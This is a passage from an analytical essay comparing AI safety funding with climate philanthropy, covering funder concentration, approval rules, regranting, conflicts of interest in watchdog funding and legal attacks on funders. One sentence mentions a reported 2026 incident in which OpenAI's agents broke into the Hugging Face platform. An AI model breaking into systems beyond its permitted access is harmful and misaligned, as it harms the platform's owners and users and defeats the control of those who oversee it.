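Several funders can approve fewer harmful projects and reject fewer good ones than a single funder would, if each holds back when no other funder likes a project. Suppose five funders, each judging independently, would each approve 10% of harmful projects and reject 30% of good ones. If they agree to fund only projects that at least two of them approve, 8% of harmful projects get through and 3% of good ones are rejected. If all five had to approve, 83% of good projects would be rejected. Edouard Morena's complaint that climate groups had to be "validated by everyone" describes something close to this requirement for unanimous approval.

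An agreement like this works only if the funders keep forming their own opinions. They can safely share facts, such as a project's accounts or a past failure, but if they share verdicts they may start to copy one another. They may be sharing too few facts now. The Coefficient grantmaker knew things that counted against some of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's choices, and wondered whether the fund's judges would have decided differently with more time and context. A reader replied that Coefficient should find a way to share what it knew with the fund.

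### Adding judges or adding donors

A donor can get a second opinion without starting a foundation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund hires evaluators, often for a month or two, to assess applications. Several evaluators judge the same applicants separately, and the process favors a group that at least one of them is enthusiastic about over a group that they all find merely acceptable. This is closer to letting any of the five in the example approve a grant than to requiring a majority. It suits unusual ideas but increases the risk of the unilateralist's curse.

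One of these temporary judges asked why Coefficient did not do the same if it was so short of staff. The judge argued that Coefficient could copy the process if a few weeks of common sense were enough, and that the fund was doing harm if they weren't. The Coefficient grantmaker answered that much of the work Coefficient was hiring for was planning strategy and finding founders, which takes far more time than answering applications. If so, the two approaches complement each other, since temporary judges can handle ordinary proposals while permanent staff start new projects.

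Oliver Habryka, who had dropped most of his work on Lightspeed Grants after Good Ventures withdrew its support, announced a similar program, Lightcone Commons, in 2026. It uses the Survival and Flourishing Fund's process but tries to make it faster, with four rounds a year. Its first donors include Jaan Tallinn and Moskovitz, despite Moskovitz's public quarrel with Habryka.

Regranting can divide funding decisions among even more people. Manifund, which lets individual regrantors choose what to fund, made 234 grants in 2025, averaging about $26,000. Coefficient's published AI grants averaged about $1.8 million. Berger uses regranting in some cases but doubts that moving grantmakers from Coefficient's payroll to another organization's saves much. He is probably right about the savings, but a grantmaker who works elsewhere can fund someone Coefficient has turned down.

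Pooled funds instead combine many people's money under one team. Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund collected $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025, or about $700 each, and made six grants. Its grantees face little risk from any one donor leaving, but they still depend on the judgment of Longview's staff. A pooled fund with independent staff can help both groups that Coefficient has misjudged, which need another evaluator, and groups worried about a donor's sudden exit, which need more donors. However, $1.5 million is less than half a percent of what Coefficient gave to AI safety that year.

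Coefficient has also given its own staff more freedom. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient approved $10 million for an institute to interest leading mathematicians in AI safety. Requiring fewer approvals gives applicants quicker decisions and lets officers act on their different tastes, but it also leaves fewer people to catch a bad grant. Officers still cannot spend Good Ventures' money on something Good Ventures has ruled out.

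### Paying for the watchdogs

Many of the new donors own shares that could lose value if a regulator or auditor restricted their company, and they may soon fund the nonprofits that check its work.

In February 2026, Anthropic revised its policy for managing the risks of its own models. Transformer reports that the new version recommends outside reviews of AI companies' safety claims and requires the reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who had moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic and led the revision, wrote that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might do these reviews. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient, so it has its own interest in the subject.

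The nonprofits have different rules about this money:

| Organization | What it does | Policy on money from AI companies and their staff |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Tests AI models for dangerous abilities | Refuses money from AI companies, their executives and people it works with on major risk decisions |
| Tarbell Center | Supports AI journalism and publishes Transformer | Refuses money from companies building advanced AI and from their employees |
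| Epoch AI | Tracks AI progress | Accepts money from large AI companies |
| Center for AI Safety, FAR AI, MIRI | Research and advocacy | No published policy on donations from these companies' employees |

METR says that it is stricter in practice than its policy and has turned down donations to protect its impartiality. But rules about who may give are easy to get around by accident. For example, an Anthropic engineer could give to a pooled fund whose staff then decide to give money to a watchdog. A watchdog that wants to stay independent therefore has to ask its funders where their money came from.

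These donations can change the field without anyone threatening a watchdog. If employees give to groups whose work they respect, groups that test models or help companies write safety policies may grow quickly, while groups that want to halt AI development get little. Holly Elmore, who runs the protest group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund the group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". The accusation is hard to test, because Coefficient's strategy of working with AI companies could also explain the refusal.

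This worry has reasonable replies. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher who has harshly criticized effective altruism, would be very enthusiastic about employees using their money to improve their own industry, because they understand it better than anyone. But he thinks they will struggle to resist competitive pressure without rules that bind the whole industry. Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a political group that advocates AI safeguards, so it is willing to fund advocacy for at least some kinds of regulation.

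Having many donors also makes a watchdog's funding more secure. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, and roughly half take part in its giving program, so no single person could end a watchdog's funding by leaving. But these donors all own the same stock, so a report that hurt the company would make thousands of them poorer at once. Many of them would also know one another. Government research institutes and older foundations have begun to fund AI safety as well, which would give watchdogs other sources of money.

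The OpenAI Foundation has a more direct conflict of interest. Nearly all its wealth is in OpenAI, and it can appoint the company's board. If one of its grantees found a serious fault in an OpenAI model, the discovery could reduce the value of the foundation's assets. The foundation could also use its power over the board to get the fault fixed, which no other funder could do.

Researchers could look for bias by comparing what a watchdog published about Anthropic before and after it accepted money from the company's employees, much as *Hall of Mirrors* did with corporate donations and public comments. Criticism of OpenAI would be a poor test, because it doesn't hurt Anthropic shareholders and may even benefit them. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, so watchdogs still have a few months to publish their rules and build a record of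 work on Anthropic for comparison.

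## How the climate and AI safety cases compare

AI safety relies on fewer donors than climate advocacy does, but the size of the difference depends on whether climate foundations with a shared plan count as one funder or several. The few published comparisons of the two fields mostly cover messages and tactics, so the comparison of funders here is largely original and rests on the cases alone.

### How concentrated the money is

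Nisbet traced $556.7 million that 19 climate funders gave for work in the United States between 2011 and 2015. Squaring each funder's unrounded percentage share and adding the results gives the Herfindahl index:

| Funder | Share of the money | Share squared |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Foundation | 17.2% | 296 |
| Hewlett | 12.6% | 159 |
| Kresge | 12.5% | 156 |
| MacArthur | 9.6% | 92 |
| Doris Duke | 7.6% | 57 |
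| The other 14 | 40.6% in total | 151 in total |
| All 19 | 100% | 911 |

Eight of the 19 funders belonged to the alliance around *Design to Win*. Together they gave $341.1 million, a 61.27% share, and the square of that share is 3,754. The squared shares of the other 11 funders add up to 205, so counting the alliance as one funder raises the index to 3,959. That is probably too high for these years, because the members were mostly choosing their own grantees by then.

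The eight AI safety funders compared in the previous section gave about $541 million in 2025, of which Coefficient gave $400 million, or 73.9%. Squaring each funder's percentage share gives 5,467 for Coefficient and 200 for the other seven combined, a total of 5,667. The forecasts for 2026 come to $1,776 million, and Coefficient's share falls to 56.3%. The squared shares are then 3,170 for Coefficient, 388 for Longview, 198 for the OpenAI Foundation and 37 for the rest combined, a total of 3,793.

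Dividing 10,000 by an index gives the number of equal funders that would produce it:

| What is counted | Index | Equivalent number of equal funders |
|---|---|---|
| Climate, 19 separate funders | 911 | 11 |
| Climate, *Design to Win* alliance as one | 3,959 | 2.5 |
| AI safety, 2025 | 5,667 | 1.8 |
| AI safety, 2026 forecasts | 3,794 | 2.6 |

Two smaller AI safety funds together give perhaps $13 million a year. Including them would lower Coefficient's 2025 share to 72% and the 2025 index to about 5,400. The 2026 index would barely change.

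AI safety appears about as concentrated now as climate was only when the climate alliance is counted as one funder and AI safety funders are counted separately, even though they also share advice and recruit from the same circles. Counting Coefficient Giving and Longview as one would raise the AI index to about 7,300 for 2025 and 6,000 for 2026. Coefficient Giving describes Longview as independent, but the climate foundations could say the same of each other.

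The two sets of figures differ in ways that could change the result. Nisbet covered five years of American work, with some years missing, while the AI figures cover a single year or a forecast and are not limited to one country. The 19 funders in Nisbet's hand-picked sample gave about $111 million a year, but the sample omits notable funders such as the Grantham Foundation. *The failure of climate philanthropy* (Gunther, 2018) put total spending against climate change at $600 million to $1.2 billion a year. Some of the gap between these figures is the 19 funders' own work abroad. If the whole gap came from many small donors, the index for the whole field would be below 50.

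The AI figures may count some money twice when one funder gives to another. Double counting seems to matter less for climate, where Nisbet had already removed the money that passed to the Energy Foundation and ClimateWorks. Attributing these two regrantors' own grants to the foundations that funded them, in proportion to what each gave, leaves the index between about 900 and 1,100.

Neither count includes governments or companies. AI companies employ many safety researchers, so a researcher who can't get a grant may still find a job at one, though this is little help to someone who wants to campaign against those companies.

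The size of a field also affects how much its smaller funders can do. Coefficient estimates that climate philanthropy totaled between $9 billion and $15 billion in 2023, about 20 times what AI safety received in 2024. If climate giving has not changed since then and AI safety funding matches the 2026 forecasts, the ratio will fall to between five and eight. A funder that provides 1% of the money in a $10 billion field gives $100 million a year, enough to support many groups that the largest funders dislike.

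### Agreement in one field, size in the other

Climate foundations had the most influence when several of them agreed. ClimateWorks was also large, with about half the field's money at first, but the foundations agreed before it was created and continued to agree after its central control ended. At a 2018 summit, 29 foundations jointly pledged $4 billion over five years, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Sciences, Publics, Politics*. That averages about $28 million a year per foundation, so none of them needed to be very large.

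The funders also didn't need a formal agreement to make similar bets. Nisbet notes "the tendency historically for grantmakers to converge on similar grant portfolios". Founders Pledge's *$178M Over Six Years* says that when its climate fund started, most climate philanthropy was betting that political support would keep growing. Founders Pledge raises money by promising to do something different, so it has a reason to exaggerate. But the Hewlett strategy that Trump's election upset within months is a good example of such a bet.

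Open Philanthropy did not need anyone's agreement, because for years no other AI safety grantmaker came close to its size. But relying on one funder left the field more exposed if that funder withdrew. The climate plan continued after McKnight left ClimateWorks, but when Good Ventures dropped several areas in 2024, there was no donor of similar size to take them over.

The contrast affects what a new funder can achieve. Another climate foundation with the same plan would have changed little in 2008. In AI safety, even a second large funder that agreed with Coefficient about everything would protect grantees if Good Ventures changed its mind, though it would not help people whose ideas both funders disliked. The contrast is not strictly between climate and AI, since Bill Gates's organization dominated the small field of energy innovation policy and then left it.

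### What grantees can fall back on

The largest climate groups get most of their money from sources other than the few large funders. EDF, for example, got 28% of its 2017 income from foundations. By contrast, groups that Good Ventures supports have often relied on it for 80% of their funding. If it left, their other donors would have to give five times as much to replace that money.

Some of this difference comes from AI safety being the younger field. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* puts all donations to AI safety in 2017 at about $9 million, and Coefficient's giving alone in 2025 at more than $400 million. (The first figure must leave out much of the OpenAI grant, which was worth $10 million a year.) Groups founded during this expansion have had little time to recruit members, and often little reason to, because one grant application could bring in more money than years of small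 donations.

Campos and Schiff add that AI changes so quickly that a research direction may become obsolete, which makes donors reluctant to commit money for long. An AI safety group may therefore have to worry about renewing its grant sooner than groups like those the Energy Foundation supported for years. But some small climate groups also have one main donor, and the news service Cipher closed when Breakthrough Energy stopped funding it.

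### Measuring results and learning from them

Climate funders can at least see whether emissions are falling, though they still have trouble working out how much they contributed. The ClimateWorks grid also showed that putting numbers on some work can draw attention away from work that has no numbers attached.

AI safety funders often don't know whether a grant helped or did harm. Human extinction can happen only once, so they have no past cases to learn from, and a year without a catastrophe is weak evidence that any particular project prevented one. Campos and Schiff report that Lightcone shut down a core program partly because it might have sped up AI development. They add that a funded researcher who succeeds may still contribute very little if ten other teams are working on the same question.

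Independent judgment is more valuable in AI safety than in climate advocacy. When the climate bill failed, every funder had to reconsider. A mistaken AI safety strategy may not fail visibly until it is too late, so a funder that disagrees may be the only available check. Refusing a grant can also prevent the work that would have shown the refusal was wrong. Campos and Schiff point out that only a few dozen people work on some promising approaches, and that without early money nobody finds out whether those approaches work. But a funder that cannot tell helpful work from harmful work can also do damage, which is the best argument for some coordination.

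Climate funders have faced harsher outside reviews of their failures. Hewlett and Packard commissioned the critical case study of ClimateWorks, which became public only because of a hack, and the Rockefeller Family Fund paid for two reports on the climate bill. No comparable outside review of Open Philanthropy's OpenAI grant seems to exist. But Open Philanthropy published its reasons for some large grants, along with its doubts, when it made them, and Dustin Moskovitz argued with critics in public.

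In both fields, people who scrutinize large funders often depend on them for money. Nisbet writes that foundations are among the main patrons of academics and nonprofit journalism, which gives scholars and reporters reason to be cautious. Inside Philanthropy reports that Nisbet had previously received money from MacArthur, one of the 19 funders in the study. In AI safety, Coefficient is the main funder of Transformer, which reports on the field. A large funder can make such conflicts hard to avoid even if it never interferes with the work it funds.

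### Money from the industry itself

The source of a fortune does not determine what later generations do with it. The Hewlett and Packard fortunes came from electronics, but the Rockefeller fortune came from oil, and Nisbet notes that the Rockefeller Family Fund now finances investigations of the fossil fuel industry and campaigns against it.

Many AI safety donors, however, still own shares in AI developers, and such ties predate Anthropic. Campos and Schiff recount that Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, then the main donor to Yudkowsky's institute, and Thiel became DeepMind's first investor. Campos and Schiff compare the close ties between AI developers and safety advocates to friendships between environmental activists and oil executives.

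The new money makes the conflict much larger. If a law reduced Anthropic's value by a fifth, the $70 billion in employees' pledged shares and matching money would shrink by $14 billion, about eight times the AI safety grants forecast for 2026. Employees might still support the law, since many people joined AI companies because they were worried about the technology. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* counts it as an advantage that AI practitioners often admit the danger, which few people in the fossil fuel industry did for many years. This is a good reason to accept their help with research, but a weaker one for letting them become the main funders of groups that may need to oppose their employers.

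### Political attacks on the money

Opponents of climate policy have begun to call for legal investigations of advocacy groups over their funding. In December 2025, 26 state attorneys general asked the US Justice Department to investigate two groups with money from the Children's Investment Fund Foundation (CIFF), a British charity that they accuse of ties to the Chinese Communist Party. In February 2026, 19 attorneys general asked for a much wider investigation in a letter from the Montana Department of Justice (2026). The letter names five European funders (CIFF, Oak, Quadrature, KR and Laudes) that gave nearly $2 billion to more than 150 American organizations over about a decade. ClimateWorks received the most, $344 million.

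The attorneys general suspect that many of these groups are unregistered foreign agents. With some exemptions, US law requires people and groups to register if they do certain political work, or hand out money, at the request or under the control of a foreign organization. Most of the attorneys general's evidence of control is ordinary grant terms. Oak visits applicants and usually makes multiyear grants. CIFF ties its payments to a work plan and milestones. KR holds back the last tenth of a grant until it approves the final report, and can send its own consultants to inspect the work.

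These terms show that funders check how grantees use the money, but they don't show who chose the strategy. CIFF gave EDF $17 million between 2014 and 2023, an average of about $1.7 million a year. That average is less than 1% of EDF's 2023 revenue of nearly $250 million, so CIFF could hardly have controlled EDF. The accusation of control is easier to make against a group that carries out a plan its funder designed. Paul Brest compared Hewlett's diesel campaign to a general contractor's work, an arrangement that a hostile lawyer could call direction or control. General operating support would be easier to defend.

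Grantees pay much of the cost of these attacks. In October 2026, West Virginia's attorney general, JB McCuskey, who had signed the February letter, was demanding a decade of internal records from environmental groups under a consumer protection law. Associated Press' *McCuskey Investigates Climate, Environmental Groups Over Alleged ‘Deceptive’ Acts* (2026) reports that at least two groups asked a judge to dismiss the subpoenas. McCuskey's office withdrew another subpoena while the Sierra Club was preparing to sue. David Cole, a law professor at Georgetown, called the investigation "frivolous" and warned that such cases could discourage political speech. Unlike the Sierra Club, a small river conservation group may have to take money from its programs to pay for a lawsuit.

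Critics could use the attorneys general's reasoning against AI safety too. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, expects to give $100 million in 2026, and American policy groups that take its money could face the same accusation. AI safety is also easier to attack through its donors. The attorneys general had to build their case from five funders and a long list of grantees, while Politico could connect congressional fellows, a think tank and a licensing proposal to one billionaire.

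### Which climate lessons carry over

Writers who compare the two fields often recommend a broader public movement for AI safety. Campos and Schiff contrast AI safety's technical outlook with that of climate advocates, who treated their cause early on as a social problem. The contrast is fair for the movements, but the largest climate funders also saw climate change as a problem for engineers, economists and negotiators. They gave almost nothing to campaigns such as the one against the Keystone XL pipeline. Open Philanthropy's preference for experts resembles that of the climate funders of 2008, and the public climate movement recommended as a model for AI safety grew largely without those funders' support.

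*Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by someone who has spent most of their career on climate, warns against waiting for a disaster to create political support. Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and Pakistan's floods in 2022 did not lead to change in proportion to the problem. The essay predicts the same for the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, unless a movement keeps up the pressure. This lesson probably carries over, since funders cannot build a movement in the few weeks when politicians pay attention. But the climate bill was so far short of Senate votes that a movement might not have saved it. Campos and Schiff also note that radical activists can help or hurt moderates, and researchers still disagree about when each happens.

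The advice to build organizations early has better support. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* credits the careful design of the Inflation Reduction Act to groups that had spent years developing policies and getting to know politicians. Open Philanthropy had already done something similar with CSET and the Horizon fellowships. Such groups also need enough other income to outlast their first donor. Breakthrough Energy, for example, closed its policy office a few months before Congress cut parts of the Act.

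Climate groups were less united than the same essay suggests. It recommends a broad coalition and cites climate as a field where everyone recognizes greenhouse gases as a common enemy, but the groups fought over nuclear power, carbon removal and the 2009 bill. A funder who insisted on unity would have had to exclude some of them. The essay argues more persuasively that clean energy became cheap enough to win over people who did not care about the climate, while safe AI may never be cheaper than unsafe AI. AI safety funders therefore cannot count on the kind of luck climate funders had when solar panels became cheap.

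Adaptation is another partial parallel. *Notes from the other existential risk* describes how climate advocates long treated preparing for a warmer world as surrender, and warns that AI safety may likewise neglect ways of helping society cope with advanced AI. A group has trouble finding funding for an idea that its whole field dislikes, or that a single dominant funder dislikes. Still, people can't prepare for extinction as they can for more cyberattacks or lost jobs, so a funder who fears extinction has a better reason to put prevention first.

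Other comparisons focus less on who should control the money. Dahlgren's *Is AI safety the new climate change?* compares the two fields' warnings of doom. Manifund's *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025) uses the roughly $10 billion a year that nonprofits spend on climate as a yardstick for how much AI safety might grow. Spending is a limited yardstick, though, because ClimateWorks roughly doubled the money for cutting emissions and still could not get a climate bill through the Senate.

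An AI safety funder could more easily use Founders Pledge's advice to prepare for the loss of political support. It could list the assumptions most of its grants share, such as that AI companies will keep cooperating with outside researchers, and then fund some work that would still be useful if those assumptions failed. Coefficient could do this without waiting for a rival funder, although its own staff would choose which of their assumptions to doubt.
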